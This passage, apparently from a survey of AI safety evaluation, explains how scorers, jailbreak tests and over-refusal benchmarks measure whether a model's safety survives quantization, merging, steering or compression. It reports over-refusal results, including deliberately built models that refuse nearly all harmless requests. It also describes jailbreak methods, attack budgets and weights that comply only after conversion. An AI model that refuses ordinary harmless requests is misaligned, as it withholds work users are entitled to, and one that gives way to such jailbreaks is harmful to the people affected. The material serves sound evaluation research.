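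A general-purpose language model can also judge replies by following written instructions, called a rubric. In theory, researchers can then change what counts as a failure by editing the rubric. But commercial models sometimes refuse to judge unsafe material. In an early experiment for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked.

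Human raters are the usual standard for checking the other three, but they are slow, and they also need a definition of an unsafe reply. Otherwise, one rater might count a partial answer as a failure while another accepts it.

A model asked for a guide to forging a concert ticket might reply, "Sure! Find a photo of a real ticket, make yours look exactly the same, and act confident at the door." The reply is unsafe in the sense that the model went along with a fraud, but it tells a forger nothing new. A keyword list would count it as a failure because it contains no refusal. The other kinds of scorer could judge it safe or unsafe.

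### Swapping the scorer

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much such differences matter. They took five published benchmarks, each with its own prompts and scorer, and tried all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, so all five scorers labeled the same replies. The table shows the results for the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks. The last column is a guess at how each scorer would label the ticket reply.

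| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate | Ticket reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% | Unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | 45% | Mostly safe |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% | Unsafe |
| HEx-PHI | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy-violating compliance | 29% | Unclear |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% | Safe |

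The ForbiddenQuestions scorer fails nearly every reply, so its scores don't distinguish safer models from less safe ones. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they ranked the models.

Unsafe rates varied more when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed fixed than when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, which seems right for so few models. Their scorers also differ in judge model, rubric and threshold all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these is responsible.

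The rankings were stable at the extremes. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination, and two models deliberately modified not to refuse stayed among the four least safe. But a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine rank positions, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six.

This is a problem for anyone testing a modified model. The original is usually an ordinary chat model, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the choice of scorer mattered less for such models. A model that has lost part of its safety probably gives more half-refusals, warnings followed by instructions, and vague answers like the one about the ticket. Scorers would then disagree more about the modified model than about the original. The study used fine-tuned models, so the effect might be smaller for a good 4-bit copy, whose replies are closer to the original's.

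Disagreement between benchmarks also depends on the type of harm. They ranked models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but agreed little on privacy, where the average was 0.29. Some scorers penalized a general explanation of how a data breach exposes people, while others marked a reply unsafe only if it gave step-by-step instructions.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found something similar with 53 models. Whether two benchmarks ranked the models alike was better predicted by how they were scored than by whether they tested reasoning, comprehension or refusal. A multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests scored by a language model. So two papers may agree that a method preserves safety partly because they used the same type of scorer.

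### How well scorers agree with people

Papers usually defend their scorer by reporting how often it agrees with people. That percentage can be misleading when most replies are safe, as in this invented example with 100 replies:

| | Classifier: unsafe | Classifier: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Person: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The classifier agreed with the person on 90 replies but missed half of the unsafe ones. A program that labeled every reply safe would also have agreed with the person on 90.

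Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The person and the classifier each labeled 10% of replies unsafe, and they agreed on 90% of replies. If they had labeled independently, they would have agreed on "unsafe" for 1% of replies (0.10 × 0.10) and on "safe" for 81% (0.90 × 0.90), or 82% in total. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had labeled half of the replies unsafe and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80.

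*MME-Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o's labels with people's. Kappa for whether a reply was relevant was only 0.63 despite high raw agreement, because nearly all the replies were relevant. Classifiers can also flag similar shares of replies but often disagree about which ones. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer from retrieved documents, three classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of replies, but their pairwise kappas were only 0.66, 0.47 and 0.48.

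*SORRY-Bench* (2024), the preprint that introduced the prompt set, compared many scorers with human labels. A keyword list reached a kappa of 0.37 and took almost no time to run. Llama Guard 2 did little better, at 0.41, and identified only 54% of the replies that people had labeled as compliance. Llama 3 70B, given a rubric, reached 0.72, and GPT-4o reached 0.79. The benchmark's own small fine-tuned classifier scored slightly higher, at 0.81. The comparison is partly unfair to Llama Guard 2, because it detects hazardous content while the human labels recorded compliance. Its developers have since replaced that version.

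A high kappa shows agreement only on replies like those in the validation sample, and compression, merging or editing can change what replies look like.

### When the intervention breaks the scorer

Vishnubhotla and colleagues provide the clearest example. They fine-tuned some models on science questions with one-letter answers and others on true-or-false questions, and some of these models then answered everything in the format they were trained on. When asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder, one model replied only "FALSE", and Llama Guard labeled that reply unsafe.

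Llama Guard flagged single-character replies often enough to distort the results. After training on the one-letter answers to science questions, Qwen3-8B's measured rate of harmful replies rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. When the researchers read the replies from one version of the 4B model, they found mostly single characters, many of which Llama Guard had flagged. Across the versions of that model, measured harm rose as the text became less coherent. Someone who saw only the scores would have wrongly concluded that training on science questions makes a model more harmful.

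Even when replies were coherent, the choice of scorer could change the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained models on general instructions and scored them with both Llama Guard, which measures harmfulness, and the SORRY-Bench classifier, which measures compliance. For the smallest Llama model, harmfulness often fell during training while compliance rose, so whether a paper reported better or worse safety could have depended on which scorer it used.

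Training on one-letter answers is an extreme case, but quantization, pruning and cache compression can also make a model repeat itself or word its refusals differently. Such changes caused the phrase list in Chen, Zhou and colleagues' cache test to misclassify replies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests classifiers under harder conditions. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four models, both directly and with four kinds of jailbreak, and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. They then ran four published safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so that guessing would be right half the time. Most did only slightly better than that. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for replies from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58%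 for replies from a larger Gemma model.

The paper concludes that such scorers do little better than chance in tests with attacks. That overstates the problem for an ordinary test, because people labeled only replies that another classifier, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They judged only 1,437 of these to be harmful, so the sample contains many replies that StrongREJECT had misclassified. Suppose a model gives 900 plain refusals and 100 doubtful replies. A scorer that gets every refusal right and guesses on the rest is correct 95% of the time. But the model's harmful-compliance rate depends entirely on the 100 doubtful replies, so the finding matters more than the 95% accuracy would suggest.

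A better rubric may help less than expected. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as scorers and found them about as accurate without a written definition of safety as with one. The researchers then changed the definition, for example by allowing any mention of self-harm and forbidding any mention of sexual content. On a multilingual set of prompts, this should have changed more than 15% of the labels, but the scorers changed only about 5%.

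The scorers were capable of following the instructions. When the researchers called the two categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the scorers followed the new definitions more than twice as well. Training seems to have given them a fixed meaning for "unsafe", which they apply even when the instructions define it differently. The tests mainly used users' prompts, but the results for models' replies were similar. A rubric in a paper's appendix may therefore be a better description of what the researchers wanted to measure than of what the scorer measured.

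### Does a biased scorer cancel out?

One could object that because safety retention compares two models, a scorer that is too strict will be too strict with both, and the error should disappear when one rate is subtracted from the other.

A formula in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows when this works. Let θ be the true share of harmful replies. The scorer's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is

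measured rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured shift = true shift × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The last factor, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a useless one. In the table, the scorer starts with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which gives a J of 0.8. The original model's true rate is always 10%.

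| What changes in the modified model | True rate | Measured rate, original | Measured rate, modified | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| It becomes less safe | 20% | 18% | 26% | +8 |
| Only its style changes, and specificity falls to 80% | 10% | 18% | 27% | +9 |
| It becomes less safe, its style changes, and sensitivity falls to 50% | 20% | 18% | 18% | 0 |

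The reply holds in the first row. In the second, the scorer correctly detects a loss but measures it as 8 points instead of 10. A poor scorer understates the loss much more. If J is 0.4, a real loss of 5 points would be measured as 2, and a paper with a 3-point margin might report that safety was preserved.

The argument fails in the last two rows because the scorer's error rates differ between the models. In the third row, as with the one-word answers, harmless replies looked unsafe. The fourth row could occur if the modified model began to apologize before giving the harmful answer and the scorer counted the apology as a refusal. In that row, the measured shift is zero even though the true rate has doubled.

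Fiedler reports a case where scorer errors did not cancel, although it concerns exam answers rather than safety. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The two language models that marked the answers scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen, because they were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Gemma and Qwen are unrelated, but a copy usually writes more like its original, so the scoring errors for those two should be closer to equal.

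*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Serving software can speed up such a model by using fewer experts per token. The researchers tested the effect of this reduction using a jailbreak prompt that forbids apologies and disclaimers. They measured the change in harmful compliance in several ways, each reported in percentage points.

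| Scorer | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | +18.4 | +6.6 |
| HarmBench classifier | +16.5 | +5.3 |
| People, counting partial answers | +17.0 | +4.7 |
| People, counting only clearly harmful answers | +13.6 | +2.5 |

Using fewer experts produced more partial answers, and Llama Guard counted at least 89% of those as harmful. By the strictest human standard, Llama Guard therefore exaggerated the loss of safety. This hardly matters for Qwen, since every version of the measurement shows a large loss. But it decides the result for DeepSeek, because the 2.5-point rise under the strictest human standard could be chance, while the 4.7-point rise under Llama Guard probably isn't. Subtracting the original model's rate did not remove the effect of the scorer's definition, because using fewer experts changed how many replies were partial answers.

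### Checks on the scorer, and their costs

Adding a second scorer is the check that takes the least extra work, because it can reuse the replies. Potraghloo and colleagues estimate that generating and scoring replies to 1,416 requests takes minutes on one graphics card. The second scorer should be of a different kind, and researchers should compare the two scorers' shifts as well as their rates. A second scorer is most useful for harmful compliance. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two language models from different families mostly agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance. Agreement between scorers is only weak evidence that they are right. The classifiers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were nearly unanimous but wrong on some requests, and when three of them failed, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time.

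A coherence check requires roughly one more scoring pass. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), GPT-4.1 first labels each reply safe or unsafe, then labels it "clean" or "gibberish" without the request. This second step would catch a model that repeats itself endlessly, but it would probably pass the word "FALSE", which is valid English. A check that also includes the request could catch that.

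Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the replies. This takes little compute, but repetitive text is easy to predict and can have low perplexity, so a model stuck in a loop might still score well.

Researchers then have to decide how to label the broken replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that "safe" is the better label. The rubric in *AfriGuard* does not count an incoherent reply as evidence of safe behavior. When a paper claims that a model's safety survived, it makes most sense to report broken replies as a third category, because a model that can't answer hasn't shown whether it would refuse or comply.

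The most informative check, and the most time-consuming, is to have people label a sample of replies without knowing which model produced each one. In Potraghloo and colleagues' study, two people labeled 587 replies this way and agreed on 97.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.93. At a minute per reply, each person would spend about ten hours on unpleasant reading.

Such labels can also correct the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the scorer's sensitivity and specificity from them and rearranging the earlier formula:

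true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the modified model in the last row of the invented table, this gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) = 20%, which is correct. Using the original model's sensitivity of 90% would give 10% and hide the loss. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the error rates separately for each model, which can double the amount of labeling.

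The samples also have to be fairly large. If 10% of replies are harmful, 200 randomly chosen replies include only about 20 harmful ones. A scorer that flags 18 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

Potraghloo and colleagues saved effort by including in their sample, for the two models in the table above, both replies to every prompt whose label had changed. Those replies determine the measured shift, so they are a good place to start. But a sample of only those replies would miss cases where a scorer labels both replies safe and is wrong about the second. To find those cases, people also have to read some unflagged replies.

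## Jailbreak tests before and after the intervention

Even a perfect scorer can only label the replies that a test produces, and a plain request often misses replies that a more persistent user would get. Researchers use jailbreak tests to elicit those replies. To claim that a model's safety survived modification, they have to run the tests on both the original and the modified model.

### Why a model can refuse and still give way

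Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi and colleagues found. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, express the consequence as a product:

P(reply | request) = P(first k tokens | request) × P(the rest | request, first k tokens)

The first factor determines whether the model refuses, and the second continues whatever opening the first produced. A plain request shows whether the model refuses, but not how well that refusal would hold up against a jailbreak.

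The invented model from earlier refuses any prompt that scores above 5 along the refusal direction. In this example, an intervention has lowered prompts' scores by 2.5.

| Test | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.0, refuses | 6.5, refuses |
| Mild jailbreak, which removes 2 units | 7.0, refuses | 4.5, answers |
| Strong jailbreak, which removes 5 units | 4.0, answers | 1.5, answers |

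Only the mild jailbreak reveals the loss. The plain request is too easy to refuse, and the strong jailbreak defeats both models.

### Fixed collections and adaptive attacks

Some jailbreak tests use a fixed collection of prompts that worked on other models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how JailbreakBench archives such prompts for later researchers to reuse. The WildJailbreak prompts that Kaya sent to 4-bit models are also a fixed collection. Because the model receives the same text before and after the intervention, the comparison is simple and easy to repeat. But the prompts may not suit the model under test, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) cites several studies in which fixed tests overstated how well a system resists attackers who adapt to it.

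An adaptive attack searches for a prompt that works on a specific model. Some attacks use the model's gradients, which indicate how a change to the prompt would change the reply. Others have a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. In a before-and-after test, the original and modified models receive different prompts, so researchers have to hold constant the search procedure and its budget, such as the number of search steps or calls to the model.

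*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, allowing each the same number of calls to the model, and shows how much the results depend on that number. After 5 calls per request, an attack that uses another model to plan its rewrites succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and one that sends randomly altered copies succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 calls, the random attack was ahead, by 96.0% to 91.5%. If researchers allowed an attack 5 calls to the original model and 100 to the modified one, they could find a huge loss of safety where none had occurred.

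### SkillSafe-Bench

SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, applies jailbreak tests to merged models. They merged two skills, separately, into each of three chat models. One skill was mathematics, and the other came from an "uncensored" model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. With four merging rules and five merging strengths, this made 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120 merged models.

Ma and colleagues gave all 120 models 400 unmodified harmful requests from HarmBench. They then ran jailbreak attacks on some of the models, using 50 of those requests chosen at random. They counted a reply as harmful only if both the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 flagged it, a rule that agreed moderately well with human labels.

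The first attack ran a 100-step gradient search against each model. The second put each request into six published framings, including the plain request, and kept the reply that looked least like a refusal. The framings were fixed rather than adapted to each model. The table gives harmful-compliance rates on the 50 requests. The plain and gradient columns cover three merging strengths.

| Model | Plain prompts | Gradient attack | Template attack |
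|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 24% | 48% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math merges | 10–24% | 28–38% | 66–76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 20% | 22% | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math merges | 4–8% | 6–12% | 22–24% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50% | 50% | Not reported |
| Mistral-7B, math merges | 54–64% | 54–58% | Not reported |

On plain prompts, the Qwen and Llama merges looked fairly similar, with rates across all 400 requests of 8% to 18% for Qwen's math merges and 6% to 8% for Llama's. They differed clearly under attack. When Ma and colleagues extended the gradient search to 500 steps for one math merge of each model, Qwen's rate rose to 40% and Llama's stayed at 12%. A third attack, in which a small language model rewrote the requests, was weaker, but Qwen's rate was again higher, at 16% compared with 8% for Llama.

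One might suspect that the template attack scored higher just because it had six tries. That isn't the explanation here, since one template on its own succeeded on 74% of requests against a Qwen merge, compared with 70% for all six together. (The total can be lower because the rule for picking the best reply sometimes picks the wrong one.)

These results support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that a low rate on plain prompts doesn't predict how well a model will resist attacks. They don't show that Llama is robust in general. He, Wen and colleagues tested the unmerged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench with larger budgets and 11 attacks, nine of which succeeded on more than 75% of requests. They scored responses with Llama Guard 4 alone, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

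### Inherited weakness and new weakness

The Qwen model was already vulnerable to jailbreaks before merging. The first row of the table shows that the unmerged model complied with 48% of requests under the gradient attack and 76% under the template attack. None of its math merges did worse, so the Qwen results are not evidence that merging caused damage that plain prompts missed.

The confusion comes from two different subtractions. One gives the attack gap:

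attack gap = a model's rate under attack − the same model's rate on plain prompts

The other gives the shift between the original and the modified model, here with both under attack.

Most of Ma and colleagues' statistics concern the attack gap. For one Qwen math merge, for example, the gradient attack turned eight safe replies into harmful ones and no harmful replies into safe ones, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.008). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) likewise sends each request to a system with and without an attack and reports the change. This is a sensible way to rate a single system, but retention depends on the shift, which requires attacking the original too. For Qwen's math merges, the shift was −10 to −20 points under the gradient attack.

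Ma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent safety gain in those negative numbers to copyright requests, which made up 13 of the 50. Their two classifiers often flagged replies to these requests, but HarmBench's official check for copied text flagged none of them. The negative numbers are therefore not good evidence that learning mathematics made Qwen safer.

They also tested merges of three other models. The next table gives the results for a single merging strength and includes Qwen2.5-7B for comparison. Plain rates come from 400 requests and template rates from 50.

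| Model | Plain: original | Plain: math merge | Plain: uncensored merge | Template: original | Template: math merge | Template: uncensored merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 42% | 16% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 28% | 54% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 14% | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 46% | 76% | 70% | 72% |

Gemma is the clearest example of a weakness inherited from the original model. It appeared safer than any other model on plain prompts, but the jailbreak templates succeeded on 64% of requests before any merging.

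Qwen2.5-14B is the most likely case of a math merge weakening a model's safety. After the merge, its rate under the template attack rose by 16 points and its plain rate by 6. But the 16-point rise is only eight requests out of 50, which could be chance, and the rate under the gradient attack fell from 20% to 10%.

Like the Llama model without its refusal direction, the uncensored merges show whether a test can detect a real loss. The template attack detected it very well in Phi-4-mini, where the rate rose by 56 points, compared with 30 on plain prompts. It missed the loss in Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate fell slightly. The templates already worked on both original models most of the time, so the rate had little room to rise, as with the strong jailbreak in the invented example. Plain prompts detected the damage in both models.

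Two of these four losses showed up only on plain prompts, so Ma and colleagues' claim that the field has been measuring the loss of safety with "the wrong instrument" goes too far for retention. The results support testing with both plain prompts and jailbreaks, and attacking the original model first. If the attack almost always succeeds on the original, a smaller budget or a weaker attack will leave room to see a change.

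A larger sample would also make small changes easier to measure. With 50 requests and rates near 50%, the 95% margin on the difference between two independent rates is about 20 percentage points either way. Testing both models on the same requests usually narrows that margin, but a 5-point shift would still be very hard to detect.

### Two audits of activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector v to its activations h as it runs:

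h′ = h + m·v

Here m sets the steering strength. Developers find the steering vector v by comparing activations on examples with and without some trait, such as agreeableness or a preferred format. Like cache compression, steering does not change the model's weights. Two audits from 2026 compared steered models with the unsteered originals under the same attacks.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits not explicitly connected to refusal. They sent each model 100 harmful JailbreakBench prompts, both plain and in two simple fixed templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the prompts' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The table shows the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, across all traits and steering strengths.

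| Model | Plain prompts | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Testing only with plain prompts would have missed most of the effect on the three larger Qwen models, but on the other three models the jailbreak templates revealed little more than the plain prompts did. A jailbreak test can therefore be much more sensitive to an intervention than plain prompts are, but researchers can't assume it will be.

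A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards agreeableness generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak. The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor. In five of the six models, the correlation between the similarity of these directions and the change in jailbreak success rate was about −0.93, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made jailbreaks easier. Yet when Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the refusal component from the vectors, the average change in those five models shrank by only 15% to 25%, which suggests that the refusal direction causes only part of the effect.

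Xiong and colleagues reran adaptive attacks against each steered model. They derived one steering vector, meant to make models refuse less often, from harmless requests paired with compliant or refusing openings. They derived another from requests for JSON output. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack (number of requests) | Original | Steered to comply | Steered to JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
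| CoP (400) | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| PAIR (50) | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP (50) | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The CoP result is solid. The share of requests on which the model resisted the attack fell from 23% to 5%, and even the formatting vector halved it. Resistance to the other two attacks also fell, but by between two and seven requests out of 50, so those results would prove little on their own.

Plain prompts also revealed a loss of safety here. Without any attack, steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct to comply raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's from 0% to 11.5%. The first result is unsurprising, since that vector was designed to reduce refusals. The JSON result is more relevant to quantization and merging, because the JSON vector, like those methods, was not meant to change how the model refuses.

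### When the intervention disables the attack

A lower success rate after an intervention can also mean that the attack has stopped working for reasons unrelated to safety. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It used two fixed collections of 50 jailbreak prompts, H-CoT and Mousetrap, both of which manipulate that reasoning. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply on a six-point scale.

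Strong cache compression cut one 8-billion-parameter model's average H-CoT rating from 2.92 to 0.78, and its score on a mathematics competition from 47% to 20%. Yang and colleagues counted refusals and failed attempts separately, and found that compression had reduced refusals and increased failed attempts. The compressed models were attempting to answer but could no longer do it well. This hinders a user who wants harmful instructions, but it isn't retained safety, and a slightly easier request might succeed.

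Lost ability doesn't explain all of their results. For the same model, 4-bit GPTQ raised the H-CoT rating from 2.92 to 3.54 but lowered the Mousetrap rating from 0.70 to 0.10. Someone who had used only one of the collections would have reported a clear rise or a clear fall. QwQ-32B got worse on both collections under GPTQ. Its H-CoT rating rose from 3.46 to 3.60 and its Mousetrap rating from 1.24 to 1.72.

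An intervention can make a gradient attack's search harder without making the model safer. Ma and colleagues compared two ways of repairing an uncensored Qwen merge. The gradient attack succeeded 24% of the time against a version of SafeMERGE that zeroes whole layers of the update, and 36% of the time against their own method. The template attack succeeded 74% and 76% of the time, respectively. They conclude that zeroing the layers had mainly hindered the search. Similarly, the gradient attack never succeeded against the original Gemma model, but the template attack succeeded 64% of the time.

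The software that runs quantized models often can't compute gradients, which prevents a gradient search on those models. Agnihotri and colleagues instead searched on a stand-in with the same rounded weights, then tested the results on the real 4-bit model. They looked for a single piece of text that, when added to requests, would jailbreak the 4-bit copy but not the original Qwen3-4B. On 426 requests not used in the search, the added text widened the difference between the two models from 8.2 to 13.6 points, as measured by a trained classifier. When measured with a list of refusal phrases, the difference was 35.5 points, because many of the copy's replies only sounded compliant.

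More than half of that modest widening of the gap came from the original model, which refused more often when the prompt included the added text. The experiment shows that some prompts affect the two models differently. It can't show how much quantization reduces safety on average, because the search selected for that difference. *All-in-One* (2026) also demonstrates that people can prepare weights that refuse harmful requests before conversion and comply after it, so safety tests should use the file that will ship.

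### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goal, what the attacker is allowed to do and what counts as success. Two rates can be meaningfully compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the test measures both accurately.

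A before-and-after test should use the same target behaviors, budget, criterion for success and way of combining repeated attempts for both models. Using the same scorer doesn't guarantee the same criterion, because its error rates may differ between the models. The target behaviors also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts on political activities from an earlier jailbreak study and judged that answering would clearly break the stated policy for only one of them.

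Researchers most easily overlook how a test combines multiple attempts at the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival attack on the same model. The paper calculated the 89% figure by generating 392 replies per request and having a program pick the most promising one, but used only a single reply per request for the 31% figure.

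If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. A paper that took the original model's one-attempt rate from an earlier publication and tested the modified model with 50 attempts would therefore report a 62-point loss of safety even if the two models were identical.

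Repeated attempts can also reveal a real change that single attempts miss. In a hypothetical example, the original model always answers 10 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 90, while the modified model has a 10% chance of answering each request on any attempt.

| Attempts per request | Original | Modified | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | +31 |
| 20 | 10% | 88% | +78 |

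The original and modified models look equally safe on average when tested with one attempt, but the modified model would be far less safe for a user who can regenerate a response twenty times.

When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's sampling more random, the one-attempt success rate stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings. But the small chance of a harmful reply spread to more prompts, so the best-of-49 rate rose. In another test, they sent Llama 2 7B each plain request 50 times with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study with a similar but not identical scorer, the best of 17 published attacks reached 88% on the same model. Repetition may therefore explain much of the success that seems to come from clever attacks.

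No single N suits every purpose. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) argues that a large N better reflects the risk in actual use, and finds that success rises with N faster for some attacks than for others. But a very large N can push the attack success rate on both models towards 100% and hide the shift. He, Wen and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate at every N up to a maximum, which takes no extra calls because the shorter runs are part of the longest one.

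Researchers can also express the difference as the average effort per successful attack. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate, then compares the result with that of an undefended model. The same calculation can compare a model before and after an intervention. If an attack averages 12 calls per request against the original model and succeeds 40% of the time, it takes 30 calls per success. If it averages 10 calls per request against the modified model and succeeds 50% of the time, it takes 20 calls per success, so the intervention has reduced the attacker's effort by a third.

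## Refusing harmless requests

Plain refusal tests and jailbreak tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything, as some broken models do, gets a perfect score.

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) deliberately built four models that refuse nearly everything. They added the refusal direction to the activations of ordinary chat models at every token. On seven sets of harmful prompts, the average harmful-compliance rate fell to 0.07% for one model and to zero for the other three. A ranking based only on these rates would put the four models first, even though they also refused at least 96% of 805 everyday instructions. When asked who Larry Page is, one of them replied that it couldn't give guidance on illegal activities such as hacking. Li, An and colleagues used these models only to train others, which refused at most 4% of the everyday instructions.

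### Three sets of harmless prompts

Everyday instructions catch only extreme cases. To find milder over-refusal, researchers use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some mention violence in a video game, and others ask for private details about fictional characters. The set also has 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by small edits, such as replacing a Python process with a person in a question about killing it. These are meant to catch models that answer everything, but Röttger and colleagues warn that they aren't a full evaluation of safety. With its original system prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly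 refused another 22%.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the process. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones that still sounded risky. Three other models then voted on which were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of 1,319 that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also has a separate set of 655 harmful prompts.

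Cui and colleagues give an example in which 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are still harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be about 1,400 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Harmful prompts are more likely than harmless ones to end up in the hard subset, because models refuse them more often. Some of the refusals counted as over-refusal on that subset may therefore be correct.

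*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which has two kinds of harmless prompt. Some are plain requests that resemble harmful ones, as in the other two sets. The others are written in the style of a jailbreak, and the evaluation set has 210 of these. They are especially useful alongside a jailbreak test, because a modified model that complies with fewer jailbreaks may simply refuse elaborate prompts more often, whether or not they are harmful. Kaya's 4-bit Llama, for example, complied with fewer jailbreaks than its original but also refused more harmless requests in the same style.

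### How far the benchmarks agree

The same model can refuse harmless prompts at very different rates on different benchmarks. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six commercial models on several benchmarks. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (one to seven prompts), but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 4.2% of those in XSTest.

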